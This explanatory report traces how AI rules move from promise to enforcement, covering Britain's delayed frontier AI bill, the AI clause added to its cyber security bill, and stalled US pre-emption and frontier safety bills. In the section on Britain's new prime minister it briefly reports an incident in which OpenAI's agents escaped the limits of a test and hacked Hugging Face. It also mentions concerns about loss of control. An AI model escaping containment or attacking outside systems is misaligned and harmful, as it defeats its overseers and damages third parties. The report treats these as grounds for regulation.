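# The gap between announced and enacted AI rules

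## What it takes for an AI rule to bind

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation covers the laws, ministry rules, official guidelines and company pledges through which governments try to steer how firms build AI systems and how people use them. The European Union (EU) has a general statute, the AI Act. The United States federal government has relied on presidential orders and, since September 2026, on an accord with six large technology companies. India's government mostly uses ministry rules made under an information technology law from 2000. Britain's government has promised a bill but not yet introduced it.

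An announced rule is one that a government or politician has said they will adopt, whether or not anybody has written a text. A binding rule applies now to a named class of actors, and some body has the power to enforce it and punish breaches. An announced rule can take years to become binding, and some never do.

### The steps from promise to enforcement

A rule made by a legislature passes through up to eight steps: promise, consultation, draft, introduced bill, enactment, entry into force, date of application and enforcement. Governments sometimes skip the consultation or hold it after the draft, and a ministry that already has the necessary powers can make a rule without a bill.

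A politician's promise of an AI rule can end with a change of mind or of government, and it has to compete with other promises. In Britain, according to the government's guide *Legislative process*, a department that wants a bill must bid for a place in the programme for the next session of Parliament, which usually lasts about a year. A Cabinet committee compares the bids and considers, among other things, whether the department could get a similar result without legislation. The Cabinet settles the list about a month before the session, and the King reads it out at the state opening. Even then, the department cannot introduce the bill until the same committee has cleared the text.

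In a consultation, a ministry or agency publishes its plans and invites companies, experts and the public to comment. Strong objections can persuade it to narrow or drop the rule. Government lawyers turn the policy into clauses, and a rule can stall at this step while ministers disagree about what they want. Britain's government publishes some bills in draft so that a parliamentary committee can take evidence and recommend changes before the formal process begins.

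An introduced bill is a text that a member has put before the legislature, and it carries much more weight in London than in Washington. British ministers usually introduce bills with a majority behind them, and *Legislative process* describes a government defeat at the first debate on a bill's principles as rare. Both Houses must then work through the text and agree on one version. In Washington any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and most of the obstacles come afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a briefing for legislators, committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and their chairs choose which ones get attention. Majority leaders in the House generally decide what reaches a vote. In the Senate a minority can hold a bill up unless senators vote to limit debate, which generally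 takes three-fifths of them. Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not passed both chambers by then lapse unless a member reintroduces them, as Senator Bingaman's office told constituents in 2010.

A rule is enacted when the body with the power to make it adopts it in final form. A British bill needs Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, after both Houses have passed it. A US president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which it rarely gets.

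After enactment, a law has a date of entry into force, when it begins to exist legally, and a date of application, from which people must obey a particular duty. *What is the difference between 'entry into force' and 'date of applicability'*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that EU regulations commonly enter into force 20 days after publication, but lawmakers often set a later date of application so that companies and authorities can prepare. Nobody can enforce the obligations until that later date. One law may have several dates of application, as the AI Act does, and lawmakers can postpone them by amending the law.

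In British law, a provision is "in force" once it takes effect, and Parliament often lets ministers choose the date. The Hansard Society's *Legislation Watch* (2026), a blog from a research body that studies Parliament, cites an estimate that 480 Acts passed between 1960 and 2020 contain at least one provision that ministers have never brought fully into force. A cap on what people pay for social care, which Parliament enacted in 2014, is still not in force. Ministers can also postpone a date they have already set. In June 2026 a minister signed an order to start earlier release for some prisoners on 2 September, and a new Prime Minister then announced a pause.

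Courts give limited help when a government does not bring an enacted provision into force. In a 1995 case brought by the Fire Brigades Union, Britain's highest court held that ministers may not lawfully decide never to start a provision, but judges cannot start it themselves or force ministers to. *Chapter 15* of New Zealand's guidelines for drafting legislation recommends that lawmakers include a backstop date from the outset, on which the law takes effect if the government has not acted.

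Enforcement is the last step. A regulator, a prosecutor or sometimes a private litigant has to find a breach and act on it. A rule that has passed every earlier step can still stall if its enforcers have too few staff or too little will.

### Statutes, delegated rules, orders, guidelines and pledges

The full climb applies to statutes. Many AI rules take other forms, which are quicker to make and usually quicker to undo.

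| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, usually with a head of state's signature | The legislature; in many countries also a court | Whatever the statute lays down, often fines |
| Delegated rule | A ministry or agency, under powers in a statute | The ministry or agency, the legislature or a court | Whatever the parent statute allows |
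| Executive order (US) | The president | The same or a later president; Congress, where it delegated the power; a court | Usually none that falls directly on companies |
| Guideline | Any public body | The body that issued it | None |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies or states | Whoever made it | None in law |

In Britain and the United States, "regulation" usually means a delegated rule, but an EU regulation is a statute that applies directly in every member state. An EU directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own law, generally within two years, according to the European Commission's *Types of EU law*. The Commission can also make delegated rules, but it may not change the essential elements of the parent law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, may revoke its power to do so.

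Delegated rules are faster to make than statutes but less durable. In *From Guidelines to Law*, an op-ed on India, Pattanaik (2026) objects that the country's AI rules come from a single ministry without a vote in Parliament, which makes them as easy to reverse as to issue. The objection is reasonable, but it is stronger where the same ministry can rewrite a rule without consulting anyone.

U.S. executive orders are weaker than they look from abroad. An order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress, and a later president can generally revoke it, according to *Executive Orders*, a legal briefing for Congress (Richards, 2021). Orders mostly direct officials and agencies, and usually affect private individuals only indirectly, according to a House committee study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001). An order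 on AI testing will therefore typically instruct an agency to do something, and will affect developers, if at all, through that agency's contracts or rules. When President Trump signed an AI order in June 2026, the Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed it but said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year, Newsday reported.

Guidelines and voluntary commitments are both soft, meaning that a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring them. A public body issues guidelines for others, while a company or state makes a commitment about its own conduct.

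### Four tests of a binding rule

A rule binds AI developers if it applies today, it names who must obey, a body has the power to enforce it, and breaking it has consequences.

This definition of "binding" is stricter than the one common among lawyers, who often mean only the type of instrument. The European Commission classes every EU regulation as a binding legal act, even if its duties start years later. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, has separate filters for whether a measure is binding and whether it is implemented, which is useful because the answers often differ.

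The White House accord of September 2026 shows how a measure can look firm and still fail to bind. It names its actors, since the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) excerpts a Semafor report that describes deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including the end of December for hiring outside safety auditors. But The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the one-page text contains no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, though such a committee cannot fine anyone without a statute.

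Statutes have to be read duty by duty, because some duties in a statute may bind when others don't. In an invented country, for example, a minister promises a law in March 2027 on frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Developers object to parts of the plan during a summer consultation. The draft would require any company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to a regulator, and let an outside auditor test each model before release.

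Ministers introduce the bill in January 2028. To get it through committee, they agree that the ministry will decide later, by delegated rule, which companies need an auditor and from what date. Parliament passes the bill, the head of state signs it in July, and it enters into force in August. The government can truthfully say it has an AI law, but a developer can disregard all of it throughout 2028 without legal consequences.

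The duties on safety plans and incidents apply from January 2029. The regulator can investigate both at once, but it can fine a company for an unreported incident only from January 2030. On 1 June 2029 the tests come out like this:

| Test | Safety plan | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies today | Yes | Yes | No |
| Names who must obey | Yes | Yes | No |
| A body can enforce it | Yes | Yes | No |
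| Breach has a cost | Yes | No | No |

That month, the duty to publish a safety plan binds, but the duty to have AI models audited does not, so it would be wrong either to report that the country "requires outside audits of AI models" or to call the law empty. The duty to report incidents will also bind in January 2030, unless parliament postpones the fines. The audit duty could remain non-binding indefinitely, because the law sets no backstop date and the ministry is under no pressure to choose a date.

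### Why the date matters for AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. Many AI safety proposals rely on government action, such as requiring independent tests before a company releases a powerful model. Such a requirement works only if it is legally binding when the company trains or releases the model. In the invented country, every model released in 2028 goes out with no legal check, and those released in 2029 still go out without an audit. Leading developers release new models every few months, so a two-year wait can span several generations.

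AI technology also changes while lawmakers deliberate. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. In between, the European Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the Parliament's research service.

Speed is the best argument for voluntary commitments. The companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, and by 3 December they had agreed to hire auditors within the month, a pace no ordinary statute could match. The accord's effect is harder to judge. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering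 professor they interviewed, saw the accord as a balance between regulation and room to innovate. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, told them that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Pascal's position is stronger for the cases that worry safety researchers most. A company can keep an easy promise for years and then abandon it when a rival is about to release a better model, which is when the promise would matter. The signatories wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

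Statutes can also change conduct before they bind. Companies hire staff and rewrite procedures in the months before a statute applies, which is why lawmakers allow that time. Companies do less if they expect the date to be postponed, and each postponement benefits those that waited.

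## The AI bill the UK government promised and has not introduced

No minister has put the promised bill on frontier AI before Parliament, so the law has no start date. In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the government made a weaker commitment in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers.

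The programme for that session also included a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the rules that protect essential services such as energy and water from hackers. Unlike the AI law, it had a title and a place in the legislative schedule. More than two years later, an AI clause is going through Parliament as part of the cyber bill.

### Two years without a text

Ministers did have a plan at first. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would come the following year. It would turn the voluntary testing agreements between leading developers and the government's AI Safety Institute into legal duties, and it would give the institute more independence from ministers. (Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in 2025.)

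Even supporters of such a law wanted a limited one. In a Lords debate that month, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), a member of the committee that had called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models said "the key thing here is proportionality". The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a think-tank paper, treated a narrow safety bill as only the first part of what Britain needed, and argued that AISI should stay a technical body and not become a regulator.

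In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers, who had meant to publish the bill before Christmas, had delayed it until at least the summer to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June 2025 it reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now planned a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright, which peers had just spent months fighting the government over in a separate data bill. Adding copyright made the bill harder to write, because it now had to satisfy publishers, musicians and film studios as well as a handful of AI companies.

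A witness told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights of a rumour that the consultation had moved to the new year. The witness also complained that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would leave out systems such as ChatGPT.

Because the bill had no text, ministers could put it off with little political damage. Once a bill exists, its sponsor has to defend the clauses and newspapers report its withdrawal, whereas a promise can lapse without an announcement. In February 2026, while a Commons committee was examining the cyber bill, the Conservative spokesman had no specific AI proposals to oppose. He recalled that the government's original plan "was to introduce an AI Bill", said he was agnostic about the idea, and asked what the plan was now, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. Two months earlier, the minister had begun his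 answer in a backbencher's debate on AI safety with growth and prosperity, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025).

A shortage of parliamentary time, the usual explanation for a missing bill, is only part of the reason here. Kyle's old department already had the cyber bill to steer through, but the first session of this Parliament ran for nearly two years, about twice the normal length, and the government gave priority to other bills.

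A new session opened in May 2026 with a second King's Speech, and again no frontier AI bill followed. Peers complained about this in a debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026). One said "We know what to do" and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, calling the government's approach chronically insufficient. Lord Holmes, who sponsored the debate, had introduced his own AI regulation bills in 2023 and 2025. Neither became law, since a backbencher's bill rarely gets far without time or support from the government.

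### A new prime minister and no department

The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that ministers under Keir Starmer had been working on compulsory testing of AI models before release, but the work lapsed. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer over the summer and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now answers to both the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department.

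Narayan, who already knew the policy, stayed in government and gained the right to attend Cabinet, but the change removed the department whose secretary of state would have bid for the bill. An unfinished policy also needs fresh agreement from a new Cabinet, and a new prime minister has no duty to finish a predecessor's drafts.

Pressure for a law grew during this reorganisation. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the letter, which the committee published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the existing law "patchy and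 confused" and pointed out that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation.

On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was blunter at the Labour conference soon afterwards. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from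 a ban. Copyright law also does not prevent anyone from training a model abroad and selling it in Britain.

### The clause in the cyber security bill

Martin (2026) reports in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the cyber bill took more than five years to develop. Ministers introduced it in November 2025 and carried it over into the new session, and it reached the Lords on 17 June 2026, according to the list of versions on UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. Although slow, it was moving through Parliament, which made it attractive to anyone who wanted AI rules and had no AI bill to amend.

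Backbenchers were the first to try to get AI into the bill. On 20 May an MP asked in the Commons whether the government would change the bill to deal with AI-enabled attacks, and the minister promised only to keep the matter "under review", according to Westminster Brief. In June the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), which would have let ministers act if they had reasonable grounds to think that an AI system in a data centre had helped to compromise an important network. Parliament's website listed the proposal with "No decision". In August Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment in the Lords that would have added "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill covers. They described it as a probing amendment, which is used to get a minister to explain what a clause means.

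On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of advanced AI, and that ministers were considering how the cyber bill could cover loss of control as well as hacking. He mentioned the reporting of near misses and the investigation of AI incidents. The government tabled its own clause on 19 October.

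Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives the fullest account of the proposed powers, from a hostile standpoint. Ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make them run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. The powers would reach developers anywhere in the world through the bill's category of critical suppliers, which could include the developer of any model that an energy company or data centre relies on. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* summarises the government's much milder description of the measure as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow.

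Both accounts could be accurate, since a power can be broadly worded but meant for narrow use. Royal Assent alone would therefore not impose detailed duties on AI developers. Ministers would still have to consult, decide which suppliers to cover and make delegated rules, and they could leave the power unused.

The clause also differs in scope from the manifesto promise. Labour promised duties on the developers of the most powerful models, whoever their customers were. According to Smith, a developer would come under the cyber regime because an essential service depends on its product. The regime could therefore cover the developer of a modest model used by a power company but not the developer of a far more capable model with no such customer.

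An amendment can move this quickly because the bill it amends already has a place in the legislative programme and has passed the debates on principle. Drafters need only write a clause that fits the bill's subject. But the clause gets less scrutiny. Smith objected that the government had tabled it at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, leaving Monday 26 October as likely the only real chance to examine it. A standalone bill would have had a debate on its principles and a committee stage in each House, probably after a public consultation.

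The clause was not yet law at the start of December. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The two Houses still had to agree on those changes before Royal Assent.

### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee opened an inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then current staff of four large developers, and published its first report on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps:

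- no agreed definition of unacceptable harms or thresholds of risk;
- no statutory power to get access to models;
- no independent check on companies' safety claims;
- too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release;
- no duty to produce evidence of safety before release;
- no mandatory reporting of incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a model;
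- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights;
- inadequate liability and redress;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee's proposals included a regulator and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Its best argument is that AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines, and voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release or that anything happens when its assessment differs from the company's. The October clause could help with access, testing and some incidents. Neither Smith's account nor the government's suggests that it would cover liability or whistleblowers.

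Prime Minister Andy Burnham seemed to be moving in the committee's direction. On 30 November he read MPs part of a letter from AISI, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. He called the day "the start of a new conversation about AI" (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript of the exchange), but six days later his business secretary ruled out a law.

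### Can one country pass such a law?

Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December that testing before release should not become a legal duty. He said that the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, and that regulating them was "not something any one country could pass a law for" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He argued that a law that lost Britain access to frontier models would be counter-productive, and that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks vanish (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The committee had not claimed it was that easy, and had said that no single approach was sufficient.

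Reynolds is partly right about jurisdiction, and the committee concedes that most leading developers are outside Britain's legal reach. Parliament cannot realistically stop a training run in Texas, but it can set conditions for products sold in Britain, as it does for cars and medicines. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Byrne made this argument in reply to Reynolds. The EU and some US states have already legislated for frontier developers on their own. In a sense, Reynolds's own government has tried to do the same, since it had a clause with worldwide scope before Parliament on the day he spoke.

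His point holds better for risks that arise before anything goes on sale. A rule about the British market does little to constrain a company that uses a powerful model only inside its own laboratories, and AISI's warning about AI that builds AI concerns that kind of use. Such a rule also does little about open-weight models, which anyone can download from abroad. The committee itself looks to an international convention to address these risks, and hopes Britain can advance one during its G20 presidency in 2027.

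The argument about access is harder to settle. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The four-point difference looks modest, and the AI Act may account for only part of it, because the EU also has strict privacy and competition rules. Britain had no frontier AI law. But these averages could understate the harm if the delayed models are the ones that defenders most need against hackers. Britain is also a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by leaving it.

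Officials have a narrower worry, which the Guardian reported and Constantin repeats, that a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models. That access is valuable, and AISI recently found that two OpenAI models could break its hardest hacking test. But it is already insecure without a law. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had spent weeks in talks with the companies and the US government to retain it. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can refuse AISI and go on selling in Britain. A statute could bar companies that refuse from selling there, which would give ministers more leverage but also give companies a reason to fight or leave. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator, as the Tony Blair Institute advised, might protect some of the goodwill.

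Nobody has shown how an American developer would respond if Britain made testing compulsory. As long as the best models come from abroad, a minister can use Reynolds's argument against a frontier bill in any session, however strong the rest of the case for it becomes.

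## Bills that stall in the US Congress and elsewhere

Britain's government has gone more than two years without publishing a frontier AI bill. Members of the US Congress have introduced many, but these stall later in the process. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### Where a bill can die

Committees stop most bills by ignoring them. A bill moves on only if the chair schedules a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on it. Bills that require little of companies tend to advance more easily. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the government's AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The office, the Center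 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already exists inside the Commerce Department.

A bill that leaves committee still needs floor time and then passage by the other chamber. On 13 January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them. In June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as passed by the Senate only. The Senate had passed an earlier version in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, so it lapsed when that Congress ended.

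A president can stop a bill just by threatening to veto it, because Congress so rarely overrides vetoes that its leaders are reluctant to spend floor time on a bill the White House has said it will reject. Any bills still pending expire when a Congress ends, which will next happen on 3 January 2027.

Some AI bills do pass. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, became law in May 2025. It had support in both parties and imposed no duties on companies for how they train or test their models. Bills that impose such duties run into a dispute about pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Several states have their own AI statutes. Most developers would like one national rulebook, but many in Congress refuse to override state laws to create it.

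Since the spring of 2025, supporters of pre-emption have made five main attempts:

| Attempt | Furthest stage reached | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill, 2025 | Passed the House; the Senate struck it out 99–1 | Republican objections and a failed compromise |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Never in the final text | Opposition in both parties |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft | Its sponsors replaced it with a narrower bill |
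| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Introduced in the House; no floor vote by mid-September | No floor time, and continuing objections to pre-emption |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Under negotiation, with no published text | No agreement between the parties before the election |

### Two attempts with nothing in return

Sponsors who doubt that a bill can pass alone often attach it to one that Congress has to pass. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill, and the House passed it. A special budget procedure lets the Senate pass such a bill by simple majority instead of the usual three-fifths vote.

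The procedure also requires every provision to affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. By the time of the vote, it would only have kept states that regulate AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). This change weakened the ban and gave senators a new reason to dislike it. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans thought their states already had good AI laws, and that others worried about popular internet grants.

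Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a milder version with Cruz that would have lasted five years and spared some state laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. She then abandoned it. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, she said Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own protections, such as a children's online safety law. A majority of Republican governors had written to Congress against the ban, as had parents whose children had died after online harms, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

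On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the ban. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Three days later Trump signed the budget bill, which no longer included the ban.

The margin of the vote exaggerates the opposition to the provision. Cruz himself voted to strike it out, and other supporters had no reason to vote for it once the compromise had collapsed. The vote is better evidence of opposition to one kind of pre-emption, which removes state rules without putting federal rules in their place.

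Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering adding pre-emption to it, and Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. State attorneys general and legislators from both parties objected, as did several prominent Republicans. In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for pre-emption, and the two chambers then left it out of their published compromise text. Unlike the moratorium, it was dropped before senators had to vote on it, so no recorded vote shows who supported it. Days later Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, but an order cannot pre-empt them as a statute can.

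### The price of removing state law

By 2026 supporters of pre-emption had to make concessions to get it. In March the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while preserving some state powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The bills that followed were meant as a trade in which Democrats and safety advocates would get federal duties on frontier developers, and Republicans and the industry would get rid of the matching state rules.

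Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to sign such a bill. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. On 4 June they and four colleagues released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

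Under the draft, companies with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge and limit catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Companies would also have had to report serious incidents and hire independent auditors, with fines of up to $1 million a day. CAISI would have become a regulator with $100 million a year. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

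Much of the trouble came from the phrase "specifically regulating the development". Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and it named two other California laws that would be affected in whole or part. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the courts would apply the phrase much more broadly. No earlier federal statute uses it, and judges reading similar clauses have usually looked more at what a state law does than at how it describes itself. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that California could not avoid a federal ban on state slaughterhouse rules by forbidding the sale of the meat. By the same logic, a state law on how chatbots treat children might be overridden if companies could comply with it only by training their models differently. Bullock also listed Texas and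 Colorado laws that the draft would almost certainly have overridden.

The draft displeased most of the people it was meant to reconcile. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the AI safety campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already run advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk but wanted a national standard to be at least as protective as the rules it pre-empted.

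Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal plan yet for frontier safety but would still do more harm than good. He considered the state laws a poor substitute for federal ones. Illinois, for example, will require audits, but companies will choose and pay their auditors, and the state has little capacity to police them, so auditors may compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards. But state legislatures have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If Congress barred states from legislating in this area and then failed to update its own law as models improved, the states could not step in.

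Timing also helps to explain why the bargain keeps failing. The states' side makes its concession as soon as the pre-emption clause takes effect, but gets federal regulation in return only after an agency has written rules and chosen to enforce them. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary whose department would have written and enforced the rules, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Industry, by contrast, worries that if Congress imposes federal duties without pre-empting state laws, companies will have to comply with both.

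### The narrower bill that replaced the draft

Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to revise the draft's sections on frontier developers. On 23 July they introduced the result as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

It covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties as companies grow. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

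| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

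The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that goes well beyond anything in the state laws. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. A breach would cost up to $10 million a day. One attraction for developers is that no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. Bullock's article had described how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw a model, which left the company without due process.

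Pre-emption became narrower. States could not place new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic frontier risk, but they could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. The summary includes no expiry date for pre-emption, which would have lapsed after three years under the June draft.

These changes won over many of the critics. Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also said that passing it looked like "a pretty heavy lift". His comments appear in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements that Trahan's office chose, but even there some supporters had reservations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted the state laws to stay until their federal replacements were ready. The timing matters because the bill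 gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the most important rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the pre-emption and complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

The sponsors had settled many of the arguments about wording, but they didn't have the support of their party leaders, and a bill seldom gets a vote without it. Bullock had observed in July that both sponsors were fairly junior and that neither seemed to have their party's leadership behind them.

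### The Senate talks

The Senate talks involved more powerful people. Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, who controls the floor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned from aides and others close to the talks. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

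Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps.

No text of the bipartisan Senate AI safety bill ever appeared, so its status is easy to overstate. Cruz cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly raised concerns. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that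 the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill."

The disagreement was partly over who would test the models. Klobuchar said that any deal had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test them. Cantwell's principles, published on 7 October, give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A duty of care without government testing leaves the first judgement about safety with the company. Government testing before release is closer to a licence, which is harder for many Republicans to accept. Pre-emption sharpens this dispute, because senators who give up more state law can reasonably ask for a stronger federal check.

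### What the midterms change

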